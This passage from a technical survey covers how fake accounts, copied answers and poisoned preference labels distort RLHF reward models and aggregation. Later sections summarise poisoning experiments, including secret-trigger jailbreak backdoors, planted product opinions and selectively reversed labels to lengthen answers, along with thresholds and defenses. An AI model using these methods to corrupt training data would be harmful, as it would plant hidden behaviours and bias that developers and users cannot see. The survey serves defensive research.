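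*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests protecting RLHF with rules that are less manipulable than Borda, such as Condorcet-consistent rules, which choose the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes whenever one exists. Nash learning is Condorcet-consistent, so the example shows that Condorcet consistency doesn't by itself limit what a lying group can gain.

Random dictatorship, the random-ballot rule from the discussion of false-name-proofness, satisfies both axioms perfectly. It picks each option with probability equal to the share of voters who rank it first, and a lie about lower choices changes nothing. A developer can carry it out by asking each voter for a favourite, but not from pooled pairwise votes alone. For example, every pair splits 50–50 if half the voters rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, but also if half rank them B, A,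 C and half rank them C, A, B. Random dictatorship never picks B in the first case and picks it half the time in the second.

### Estimating shares from pairwise votes

Kim and colleagues use the pairwise votes to put an upper limit on each group's size. Everyone whose favourite is A votes for A against every rival, so the group can't be larger than A's lowest vote share in any head-to-head contest. They call this lowest share u, and give each answer a probability proportional to its u. In the 23-voter example from the first section, the result is:

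| Option | Voters who rank it first | Lowest head-to-head vote | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 (35%) | 8, against C | 28% |
| B | 9 (39%) | 11, against A | 38% |
| C | 6 (26%) | 10, against B | 34% |

A gets 79% of its due, so α is 0.79 here. In general, α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the u values, which a developer can calculate from the votes. With two options, the limits are exact and the policy is perfectly proportional. With M options, no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee an α above 2/M.

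In the same example, two of the nine voters who favour B can make B win outright under Borda by falsely ranking C last. Under the proportional rule, all nine together can't raise B's share above 38% by changing how they rank A and C. In general, the theorem guarantees only that a lying group's favourite gets at most u/(u + 1 − w). This is never more than (1 + w)/2, which is 55% for a group with 10% support.

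A developer may want to give popular answers more than their proportional share. Kim and colleagues' softmax version does this by multiplying each u by e^(b·u) before rescaling. At b = 0, the policy is the one in the table. At b = 10, B gets 56%, C 33% and A 11%. As b grows without limit, B's share approaches 100%, and in general the policy becomes Condorcet-consistent. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can be both Condorcet-consistent and proportional, even approximately, so a developer has to choose a point in between.

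### What fakes do to a group's share

The second axiom limits a group that lies about its preferences, but takes the group's size as given. If a group with a share w of the genuine voters adds s fakes per genuine voter in the whole population, its apparent share becomes

(w + s)/(1 + s)

If a group of 1,000 among 10,000 genuine voters adds 500 fake voters, its share rises from 10% to 14.3%. Kim and colleagues' limit still applies, but with this larger share in place of w.

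The table compares majority voting with the proportional rule when there are two options and 10,000 genuine voters. The attacker adds 1,000 fake voters for the less popular option.

| Genuine split | Majority, no fakes | Majority, 1,000 fakes | Proportional, no fakes | Proportional, 1,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 0.520 | 0.480 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| 60–40 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.509 |
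| 90–10 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.755 |

Fake voters always shift the proportional rule's result but can't reverse it. With 60–40 and 90–10 splits, majority voting with fakes does better than the proportional rule without them. When there are two options and no fakes, the proportional rule does worse than majority voting by (1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the majority's share. This gap peaks at 0.125 for a 75–25 split.

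Proportionality is also risky when one of the answers is harmful. If no genuine voter wants that answer, its share under the formula is the Sybil share. With 100 fakes among 10,000 genuine voters, a model choosing between two answers would give the harmful one about 1% of the time, whereas under majority voting it would never do so.

### Experiments with proportional training

Kim and colleagues first tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They sampled 100,000 pairwise votes, trained each policy, and repeated this 50 times. The win rate is how often voters prefer the policy's choice to a random film.

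| Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional, b = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 |

A random choice has a win rate of 0.5, so the proportional policy keeps only about a third of RLHF's advantage over chance. But a group gains much less by lying. On average, a lying group raised its favourite's probability by 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning and 0.0009 under the softmax version with b = 1.

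They then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 10,000 votes from 1,000 simulated people about their favourite colours. They compared the proportional policy with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairwise votes without a separate reward model. DPO had a win rate of 0.857 against the original model and an α of 0. The proportional policy had a win rate of 0.616 and an α of 0.088, so at least one colour still got less than a tenth of the share it was due.

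On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 standing in for the voters, the differences were much smaller. When groups differed in the style they liked, the proportional policy had a win rate of 0.840 and an α of 0.50, compared with 0.848 and 0.38 for DPO. When they differed in expertise, the proportional policy had 0.761 and 0.14, compared with 0.770 and 0.13 for DPO. GPT-4.1 also sorted the answers into groups, and Kim and colleagues say its errors make the comparison less clear. None of these experiments included fake voters.

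### Records that could contain anything

Other work makes no assumption about what attackers want. Kleine Buening et al. describe a 2024 method by Mandal et al. for data in which an attacker may have manipulated a fixed fraction of the training records, including both the answers compared and the votes. Bukharin et al. and Cheng et al. also allow for a fraction of bad records, but only records with reversed votes.

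The narrower assumption is enough for Sybils on a labeling platform that assigns the pairs, because the worst a fake account can do is give the wrong vote. It is not enough for a chatbot's feedback button if attackers write their own prompts, because they then choose what the record is about as well as which answer wins. Only the broader kind of guarantee covers that. In both cases the fraction counts records, not accounts, so an account that labels ten times as much uses up ten times as much of it.

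No rule that uses only the pooled votes can remove the damage from Sybils completely, even with unlimited data. If the votes are split 50–50 and 5% may come from Sybils, genuine support for A could be anywhere between 47.4% and 52.6%. Choosing either answer outright could lose 0.053 in welfare. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case loss to 0.026, the lowest any such rule can achieve. At a Sybil share of 20%, the unavoidable loss is 0.125. Adding genuine voters helps only if it reduces the Sybil share.

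### What ordinary training loses with honest voters

These losses need a baseline, because ordinary RLHF doesn't maximise welfare even when everyone is genuine and honest. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, which is the worst-case approximation ratio inverted, so that larger numbers are worse. They give the exact form of the η/2 limit from the first section, where η measures how sharply votes respond to differences in satisfaction. If satisfaction lies between 0 and 1, each voter makes one comparison and there are many options, every rule has a distortion of at least

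(η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η)

Nash learning achieves exactly this. For Borda, the distortion is higher, but at most the square of this number.

| η | Votes for an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

People with strong preferences bear the loss, because they can't vote for their preferred answer more than 100% of the time. Suppose 20% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while the other 80% get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other answer. At η = 5, the minority votes for A 99.3% of the time, and the majority votes against it 62% of the time. Every contest is then nearly tied, although A gives an average satisfaction of 0.20 and the other answers give only 0.08.

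When the training penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η, and without limit if the developer chooses the compared pairs in certain ways. Nash learning keeps its guarantee. In Gölz and colleagues' construction, almost all the comparisons involve an answer that the starting model hardly ever gives. This could happen if a developer compares a model's answers with essays written by experts.

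An attacker can exploit the same construction. Suppose genuine voters get a satisfaction of 1 from the expert's essay, 0.2 from answer A and 0 from answer B. At η = 5, they choose A over the essay 1.8% of the time and B over the essay 0.7% of the time. If Sybils with 1.2% of the votes always choose B over the essay and the essay over A, B beats the essay more often than A does. The reward model then ranks B above A, although genuine voters prefer A 73% of the time when they compare the two directly. The attack fails if the developer collects enough direct comparisons between answers the model can give.

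### How far each participant moves the result

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that a model trained with RLHF affects everyone's welfare exactly as if it answered each question by drawing a labeler at random and following that labeler's choice. This makes RLHF proportional, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' proof that the winner takes all.

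The two results make different assumptions about the last step of training. The random-labeler result assumes that the model's answers follow the fitted probabilities, as they do at β = 1 in the 52–48 example from the first section. Kim and colleagues assume that training maximizes the reward without limit, so β is very large. The effect of fake votes also depends on β. In that example, 401 fake votes for B reduce A's share of the model's answers by 2 percentage points at β = 1 and by 48 at β = 50.

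The same paper defines a participant's externality as the change in other people's welfare when her data is added to the training set. When labelers have equal weight, each of N participants has about 1/N of the influence, and someone with 401 accounts has 401 times as much.

Labelers gain less from lying when their honest choices are already consistent. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that the gap between RLHF and random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as labelers' choices become more consistent. A labeler who already votes for A 99% of the time can add only one percentage point to that rate by exaggerating, but a second account still doubles his influence.

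In this setting, a majority vote on each question is strategyproof, as is random dictatorship. Majority vote avoids the restriction to dictators and rules with only two possible results because people's preferences are a weighted sum of features and the method settles each question separately. Random dictatorship can still lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care strongly about something and most people weakly want the opposite. The researchers found no such extreme pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and random dictatorship lost only a limited amount of welfare in each.

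They also propose two ways to correct the result. A welfare floor guarantees everyone a minimum by giving extra weight to participants who would otherwise fall below it. In the chatbot data, which had 2,387 annotators, a small number of people needed this protection, and including them made the result worse for everyone else. An externality limit instead reduces the weight of anyone whose participation harms the others too much.

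Fake accounts could probably exploit both the welfare floor and the externality limit. A welfare floor rewards an account for appearing to be badly served, so an attacker could report extreme preferences and receive extra weight. The externality limit applies to one account at a time. If an attacker spreads his influence over 401 accounts, each does little harm, and the calculation for each counts the other 400 among the people to be protected.

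## Methods that discount near-copies

A developer can look for inputs that resemble one another and count them as fewer inputs, instead of limiting each account separately. The inputs may be answers that voters compare, messages in a feed, or reports from AI agents.

### Copied answers in a reward model

The oldest version of the idea concerns candidates in elections. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman called a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether a clone wins or which other candidate wins. The Borda count fails this test, and a reward model fitted in the standard way fails it for the same reason.

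*Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, proves the failure with three groups of voters. In the accompanying experiment, similar groups judge descriptions of Paris. Forty percent of voters prefer romance, then art, then food; 30% prefer food, then romance, then art; and 30% prefer art, then food, then romance. The table uses the numbers from the proof. The averages count each answer's contest with itself or its own copy as a tie.

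| Answer | Votes against romance | Votes against art | Votes against food | Average win rate | Average after someone copies the food answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | – | 64% | 45% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Art | 36% | – | 64% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Food | 55% | 36% | – | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Most voters prefer art to food, so a second food answer gives art another easy win and romance another narrow defeat. Art moves into first place although nobody's opinion has changed. Standard fitting also includes a penalty that pulls the scores towards zero (regularisation), but the scores still follow the average win rates. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can therefore add many copies of the answers it beats to the dataset.

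If the copies are exact, a developer can merge their records before training. Language models rarely produce the same text twice, though, so most copies differ by a synonym or a rearranged sentence. Procaccia and colleagues handle these by giving each answer x a weight w(x) and choosing the scores r that minimise

−Σ w(x)·w(y)·p(x beats y)·log P(x beats y) + (λ/2)·Σ w(x)·r(x)²

Here p is the share of votes that x won against y, P is the share that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With equal weights, this is the standard method.

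The weights come from an embedding, which turns each text into a point in space so that similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Two near-copies split one region between them, so each gets less weight than it would without the other. The fitted scores then follow a weighted average win rate. In the Paris example, if romance and art each have a weight of one third and the two food answers share the remaining third, the averages return to 0.53, 0.50 and 0.47.

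Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance δ, adding a sufficiently close copy of an answer changes no existing score by more than δ, and the copy's own score is within δ of the original's. In their proof, halving δ requires the copy to be about four times closer. They assume that each voter's satisfaction changes smoothly between neighbouring answers and that the data contain the true vote shares for every pair of answers. The proof covers only one added copy, and its bound loosens as the smallest weight in the dataset shrinks, so it may give little protection against hundreds of copies.

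For the experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write the descriptions of Paris and choose between them as a member of each group would. One dataset had 1,000 comparisons of answers about food, art and romance. A second dataset, also with 1,000 comparisons, included answers about restaurants as well. With standard training, the topic with the highest average score changed from romance to art when restaurant answers were included. With the weights, romance kept the highest average score and the scores barely changed. The researchers built the dataset to contain near-copies, and say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

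The weights protect against copied options but not against fake voters, who may even be able to exploit them. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, three answers sit at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy is added a tenth of a side away, it gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. With honest votes this does little harm, because voters treat the two answers alike. But an attacker who submits a near-copy and uses fake accounts to vote on it would control most of the weight that the original used to have.

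Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object to this unequal treatment of near-copies and to the jumps in weight it causes. The original's weight falls towards zero as the copy approaches the corner, but when the two coincide, each gets half.

The clean cost of the weights is unknown. If the answers are spread evenly through the space, the weighted and standard methods agree, so nothing is lost. In the Paris example with the copied answer, the weights raise welfare because romance has a higher average reward (2.5) than art (2.3). In other datasets they could lower it. For example, an answer in the wrong language might lie far from all the others and receive a large weight, and every other answer's score would then depend heavily on how it compared with that one. The experiment tested only whether the scores stayed stable, not whether they predicted votes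 outside the training data.

### Weights for messages in a feed

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, study social media campaigns that post many variants of one claim to make it look popular. They assume that someone has supplied a measure of distance between messages, and look for weights with these properties:

- Positivity: every message gets some weight, so an attacker can't silence a message by copying it.
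- Symmetry: messages in equivalent positions get equal weights, and near-copies get nearly equal weights.
- Continuity: a small change in the messages causes only a small change in the weights.
- Locality: adding near-copies of a message hardly affects messages further away than a chosen distance.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that simply requiring a group of near-copies to keep the weight of the original doesn't work, because tiny differences in wording would produce large differences in weight. Suppose one message stands apart and three others lie close together, so that each side gets half the weight. If the three are equally far from one another, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one message and get 1/8 each, while the third gets 1/4. All three can be arbitrarily close together in both cases. Locality is a weaker requirement,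 because it constrains only the weights of messages further away.

The method in Berriaud and colleagues has four steps:

1. Pick a radius r and link any two messages whose distance is at most r.
2. Put two messages in the same group if they are linked to each other and have the same links to everything else.
3. Give every group an equal share of the weight, and divide it equally among the group's members.
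4. Repeat for every radius from 0 to a maximum α, and average the results.

Averaging over radii avoids choosing a single cut-off between copies and independent messages. Suppose α is 1, three near-identical messages are 0.1 apart, and a fourth message is 2 away from all of them. For radii below 0.1, no messages are linked, so each gets a quarter of the weight. From 0.1 upwards, the three near-copies form one group, so the distinct message gets half. On average, the distinct message gets 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.475, and each near-copy gets 0.175. The table shows how the distinct message's share changes when there are more copies, or when the copies differ more.

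| Other messages | Distinct message's share, equal weights | Distinct message's share, graph method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, 0.1 apart | 25% | 47.5% |
| 100 copies, 0.1 apart | 1% | 45% |
| 3 copies, 0.5 apart | 25% | 37.5% |
| 100 copies, 0.5 apart | 1% | 25% |
| 100 messages more than 1 apart | 1% | 1% |

The effect of the copies depends heavily on their variety and only slightly on their number. Raising α to catch more varied copies can wrongly group a distinct message with them. With α at 4, every radius of 2 or more would link all four messages into one group, and the distinct message's share would fall to 37%.

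Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on a campaign's total weight that doesn't depend on how many copies it posts. When all radii count equally, the limit is the weight that the target message and its neighbours had before the attack, plus 2n²ρ/α, where n is the number of messages before the attack and ρ is the greatest distance between the target and a copy. For a feed of 30 messages, the added term is below 100% only if ρ is less than α/1,800, so the formula rarely guarantees useful protection. The method did much better in simulated feeds of that size, where the campaign's share levelled off as copies were added, at a height roughly proportional to ρ/α.

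### Agents that read the same document

Two AI agents can write very different reports from the same document. Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the question beyond what the other reports contain, regardless of who wrote it or how original it looks.

You generally can't tell from the text of two reports whether they have a common source (see the first section). Bara measures the resulting error with two agents who are each right 70% of the time and both predict that a company will default. Starting from even odds, the probability of default is 70% if the second agent copied the first, and 84.5% if they worked independently. An aggregator given only the predictions must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

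Treating all reports from one document as a single report would be too strict, because a second reader may correct the first one's mistakes. In Bara's shared-root model, the document's figure differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each agent's reading of the document adds an error with variance ν². If m agents read the same document, the average of their estimates has an error variance of

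σ² + ν²/m

More readers reduce only the second term. However many there are, they can't correct the document itself.

Agents that run on the same model also tend to misread a document in the same way. If their reading errors have a correlation of γ, the variance becomes

σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m

so even the reading errors don't average out completely. Bara's aggregation method groups the reports by document, averages the estimates in each group, and weights each average by 1 divided by its error variance.

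Suppose 15 agents read one document and estimate a company's revenue at 460 on average, while one agent reads another document and estimates 540. Counting every report equally gives 465. With the variances Bara measured (about 2,519 for σ² and 5,108 for ν²), allowing for the shared document gives 482. Allowing for shared reading errors as well, with Bara's estimate of 0.72 for γ, gives 496, close to 500, the midpoint of the two estimates.

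In the experiments, a small model from Anthropic's Haiku class read short memos about the revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue directly and two others indirectly, and the model had to work out the total. The memos were slightly wrong by design. Bara estimated the variances on 100 companies and tested the method on 300 others by checking how often a 95% interval contained the true revenue.

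When the aggregator ignored the shared source, coverage fell from 94% with one report to 26% with 32 reports from the same memo. When it allowed for the shared memo, coverage stayed between 85% and 94%. Also allowing for shared reading errors raised coverage to 94–95% throughout. Bara tried this correction only after seeing that the simpler one fell short, but estimated γ on the separate set of companies. By these estimates, 32 agents reading one memo are worth about 1.2 agents reading separate memos.

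Bara also measured what the method loses when there are no copies. With 16 reports from 16 different memos, the method that allowed for shared sources and the method that ignored them both had 92.7% coverage and the same average error. This is unsurprising, because with one report per memo the two methods use almost the same formula. This result depends on correct source labels. If a developer wrongly labelled all 16 reports as coming from one memo, the average would stay the same, but the aggregator would treat them as about 2.7 independent reports, or 1.2 with the correction for reading errors, and greatly overstate the uncertainty.

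These numbers come from testing one small model, which often made arithmetic mistakes, on one kind of task with synthetic documents. A stronger model might make fewer reading errors, leaving fewer for a second reader to correct. Its remaining errors could be either more similar to one another than the small model's or less similar.

### Copies of judges

The first section's formula for effective votes on a panel of AI judges is the same as Bara's, except that it uses the correlation between the judges' errors instead of the shared document.

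*SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check product labels for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though the panel outperformed each individual judge. A new prompt for a model already on the panel therefore adds less than a model from another family.

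Labelling judges by family and discounting within each family would remove only part of the overlap, since a correlation of 0.34 remains between families. Hossain and colleagues found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors. It is safer to treat each pair of answers as one observation, however many judges voted on it. Ten judges who vote on 100 pairs then provide 100 observations instead of 1,000. Hossain and colleagues show that this can change which conclusions are statistically significant. This method corrects the stated confidence but leaves each judge's weight unchanged, so it can't make a good verdict bad or correct an error that most of the judges share.

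### Sincere agreement and disguised copies

Discounting near-copies can also reduce the weight of people who agree for good reasons, because their views resemble one another too. In one feed simulated by Berriaud and colleagues, an attacker added 20 variants of a message to 26 existing ones. With equal weights, the variants had close to half of the total weight, and the graph method cut this to about the share of a few independent posts. But the method also discounted six similar posts from independent users. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is unavoidable when the distance measure can't separate organised agreement from genuine agreement.

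Weighting votes with the graph method could nearly erase a majority's lead. Suppose each of the 10,000 voters in the 5,200–4,800 example gives a short reason for their choice, and a developer applies the method to these reasons. Reasons on the same side are 0.05 apart, reasons on opposite sides are more than 1 apart, and α is 1. The two sides then form two groups at almost every radius, so A's share drops from 52% to 50.1%. With a 90–10 split, it drops from 90% to 52%. A keeps its majority in both cases, but a policy that follows the shares would treat them almost as ties. This is close to the result for false-name-proof rules, which count any number of identical ballots as one.

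An attacker who varies the wording would do better than under majority rule, where he needs 401 fake votes for B. One fake voter with a reason unlike anyone else's forms a third group and raises B's share from 49.9% to 66%. Ten fake voters with ten unusual reasons raise it to 89%. Real voters would give more varied reasons than the voters in this example, which would reduce both the discount and the attacker's advantage. Still, a method that rewards variety favours anyone who can produce it easily, and a language model can write ten different reasons in seconds. Berriaud and colleagues designed the method for feeds, where showing a range of views may matter more than measuring how many people hold each one.

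Bara tested how well similarity identifies shared sources when wording is misleading. For each of 200 fictional companies, four reports were based on either one memo or four. Bara then replaced the reports' explanations with versions in either similar or different wording and left the estimates unchanged. A program grouped the reports by the similarity of their explanations. Changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.4, while changing the number of memos from one to four altered it by 0.04.

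The program wrongly merged 62% of the pairs of reports that came from different memos but had similar wording, and wrongly separated 85% of the pairs that came from the same memo but had different wording. No other similarity threshold brought both error rates below 85%. When reports from one memo differed in wording, the intervals' coverage was 12.5 percentage points lower than when the wording was similar. Bara made the wording misleading on purpose and tested only one way of grouping reports, so these rates don't indicate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. They are more relevant to attacks, because an attacker would also choose misleading wording.

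Better measures of distance could reduce both kinds of error. Social media researchers already compare accounts by the links they share, the images they reuse and the times at which they post. Two strangers who both want a more cautious chatbot will probably write similar comments, but they are unlikely to post at the same minute every day. Discounting accounts that behave alike would therefore spare more genuine voters than discounting accounts that agree. An attacker can also vary his accounts' behaviour, though this takes more work than rewording a comment. Berriaud and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much such a defence suppresses campaigns and harms genuine users in real data.

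Recording where each report came from avoids the problem of misleading wording, but the records have to be honest. If independent sources carry more weight, all participants have a reason to hide that their source is shared, and Bara leaves open how to make honest disclosure worthwhile. A developer who runs its own panel of AI agents can record which model and documents each agent used instead of relying on the agents' word, but it has no such record for outside accounts that submit feedback.

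## Experiments with false votes and robust training

A developer that can't tell where outside feedback came from will train on some false votes. Researchers have planted false preferences in public datasets to measure how many it takes to change a language model. Others have tested whether more robust ways of combining votes reduce the damage, and what drawbacks they have when every vote is genuine.

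### A secret trigger word

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated labelers who want a chatbot to abandon its safety training on command. These labelers put a secret word in their prompts and vote for the more harmful of two answers. If the attack works, the chatbot behaves normally until somebody types the word.

They planted false labels among about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to teach a model to be harmless. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. Accuracy in the table is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the safer answer higher.

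| False labels | Ordinary prompts, 7B | Prompts with the secret word, 7B | Prompts with the secret word, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would not notice the attack. With 5% false labels, accuracy on prompts with the secret word is close to 27%, which means the reward model's output matches the attackers' preference about 73% of the time. It has therefore learned that preference about as well as the genuine one.

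The attack needs so few labels because honest labelers never use the secret word. The attackers cast 0.5% of all votes but 100% of the votes on prompts that contain it. A median or a supermajority wouldn't help on those prompts, since there are no honest votes to outweigh the false ones.

Changing the chatbot itself took about ten times as many false labels as changing the reward model. When Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots with the 7B reward models and tested them on 224 prompts, the secret word had a clear effect only when at least 5% of the labels were false, at both model sizes. During reinforcement learning, the attackers no longer choose or label the answers, and the chatbot has to produce a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it. If all the false labels concerned one topic (murder), 3% was enough, but the effect barely spread to other topics.

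It was also enough if the chatbot trained for two passes over the data instead of one. But two passes at 3% had a weaker effect than one pass at 5%, even though the chatbot trained on more of the attackers' prompts. This suggests that the share of false labels matters more than their number. If so, an attacker would need ten times as many false labels for a dataset ten times as large.

The attack depends on the same person writing the prompt and ranking the answers, as in Anthropic's dataset. Rando and Tramèr mention that a developer could give these jobs to different people. If attackers held 5% of the accounts and the developer sent each prompt to a random labeler, attackers would rank only one in twenty of their own prompts. Honest labelers would rank the rest and train the reward model to ignore the secret word. This would cost the developer very little, but the experiments don't test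 it.

### Adding votes for a product

Someone with extra accounts adds records instead of rewriting existing ones. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest experiment to this. It added new comparisons to two datasets, favouring answers that praised or criticised a particular subject, such as Coca-Cola, Shell or refugees. The attack did not rely on a secret trigger word, so it affected ordinary users.

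One dataset, SHP, has 349,000 comparisons derived from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit. The other, HH-RLHF, has 44,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. The reward models and chatbots were based on FLAN-T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion parameters. The table gives averages over six subjects and both kinds of opinion.

| Dataset | Comparisons added | Accuracy on honest comparisons, before and after | Attacker's answer beats the voters' favourite, before and after |
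|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 3,500 (1%) | 72.6%, 72.7% | 65%, 90% |
| HH-RLHF | 2,000 (4.6%) | 71.8%, 71.8% | 22%, 88% |

On SHP, the reward model scored the attackers' answers higher than the Reddit comments even before the attack. A language model had written those answers, and they were probably more polished than the comments.

The 1% figure also understates the attackers' share on SHP. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot learned to imitate one good answer per prompt, and the attackers supplied 5.1% of those examples.

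Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained the chatbots in three rounds. In each round, the chatbot wrote 32 answers to every prompt and learned to imitate the one with the highest reward. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the desired opinion became more common over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers at the end. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded.

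Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts to plant praise, at least 95% of the final answers mentioned the subject favourably. A developer would soon notice a chatbot that brings up Coca-Cola in nearly every conversation, so a real attacker would probably aim for a weaker effect.

The attack always succeeded when the chatbot expressed the desired opinion in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. Such a small share can be enough partly because the chatbot makes 32 attempts at each prompt. If each answer has a 5.3% chance of containing the opinion, at least one of the 32 contains it 82% of the time, and a corrupted reward model can then select that answer. If the chance is 0.1%, at least one answer contains the opinion only 3% of the time.

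The attackers therefore benefit from corrupting both the examples that the chatbot imitates and the reward model that selects among its answers. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the corrupted chatbot's answers, it picked few that mentioned the subject, unless most of the answers already did. They suggest taking the examples and the reward model's training data from different sources. Rando and Tramèr likewise assume that the attackers' prompts appear in both training stages. Separate sources would leave the developer with less training data at each stage, but neither study measured how much this would reduce performance.

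SHP's labels come from Reddit votes, so fake accounts could influence the training data without any access to the developer's systems. A person with enough accounts could post a comment, vote it up and wait for someone to collect the data. Baumgärtner and colleagues instead added finished comparisons to the data, so their experiment doesn't show how many accounts this would take.

These models are much smaller and older than current chatbots, so the thresholds may have changed. Size alone may not matter much, since the 13B chatbot was no harder to corrupt than the 7B one, and a reward model a quarter of the usual size was also vulnerable to the product attack.

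### Choosing which labels to reverse

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) criticise the use of trigger words, because labelers usually can't write prompts and a strange word in the data is easy to spot. Their simulated attacker only reverses existing labels, aiming to make a chatbot write longer answers. Longer answers cost more because developers commonly charge by length.

They trained LLaMA-7B on a public safety dataset of 330,000 comparisons with 5% of the labels reversed. They tried two methods of choosing which labels to reverse, both limited to labels that favoured the shorter answer. One method chose among these at random, and the other chose pairs whose answers differed a lot in length but little in quality, so that the chatbot would stay safe and the attack would be harder to notice.

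| Labels reversed | Average answer, in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| 5%, at random | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5%, selected | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |

The selected reversals lengthened answers by about twice as much as the random ones and did less damage to safety. An experiment with random errors can therefore underestimate what a capable attacker achieves with the same number of labels.

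Choosing the best labels requires access to the whole dataset and a clean reward model, so the attacker would have to be an insider. A fake labeler sees only the pairs the platform assigns. The random version is closer to what fake accounts could do by always choosing the longer answer.

Fake accounts would need to cast more than 5% of the votes to reverse 5% of the labels, because honest labelers would sometimes have chosen the longer answer anyway. The clean reward model preferred the longer answer in 41.5% of test pairs. If honest labelers do the same, a fake account changes the label on about 58% of its pairs, so fake accounts would have to supply about 8.5% of the labels.

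### Looking for comparisons that don't fit

Reversed labels can contradict the rest of the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A must lead C by two and beat it 88% of the time. If the records show C beating A, at least one of the three comparisons is wrong. With many answers, a single corrupted pair stands out because it contradicts many honest ones.

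Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula (2024), in *CURATRON*, use this idea to repair data before training. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the vote share for each pair of answers into a score gap, using ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share.
2. Split the table of gaps into two tables that sum to it. In one, the gaps are consistent with one another. The other is zero almost everywhere.
3. Treat the second table as corruption, discard it, and rank the answers by the first.

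They prove that this works however badly an attacker distorts a corrupted pair, as long as few pairs are corrupted. With n answers, fewer than n/(512μ²r) of any answer's comparisons may be corrupt. Under the Bradley–Terry model r is 2, and μ, which measures how unevenly the information is spread over the answers, is at least 1. At best, the proof therefore allows fewer than one corrupted comparison in 1,024, which means none when there are 1,000 answers.

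Fake voters can also spread their votes across all pairs. If they cast 4% of the votes on every pair, each entry in the table shifts slightly, and nearly all the corruption can look like honest data. For instance, if the fake voters vote as the Bradley–Terry model would predict for a different set of scores, the combined gaps may remain almost perfectly consistent.

Genuine voters can also be inconsistent. No set of scores can reproduce the cycle of majorities in the 23-voter example, so a method that expects consistent scores will remove part of a real disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues also cover models with a larger r, which allow more complicated patterns but tolerate fewer corrupted comparisons.

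### Panels with faulty judges

Developers who use a panel of AI judges usually take the mean of the judges' scores. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) instead treats each judge's scores for an answer as a single point and takes the geometric median of these points, which is the tug-of-war rule discussed earlier for votes on several criteria.

The geometric median comes with a useful guarantee. If a share α of the judges may report anything and the rest are within a distance r of the truth, the result is within

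r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of the truth. The factor is 1.03 when 20% of the judges are bad, 1.34 at 40% and 1.74 at 45%, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half. The mean offers no such guarantee.

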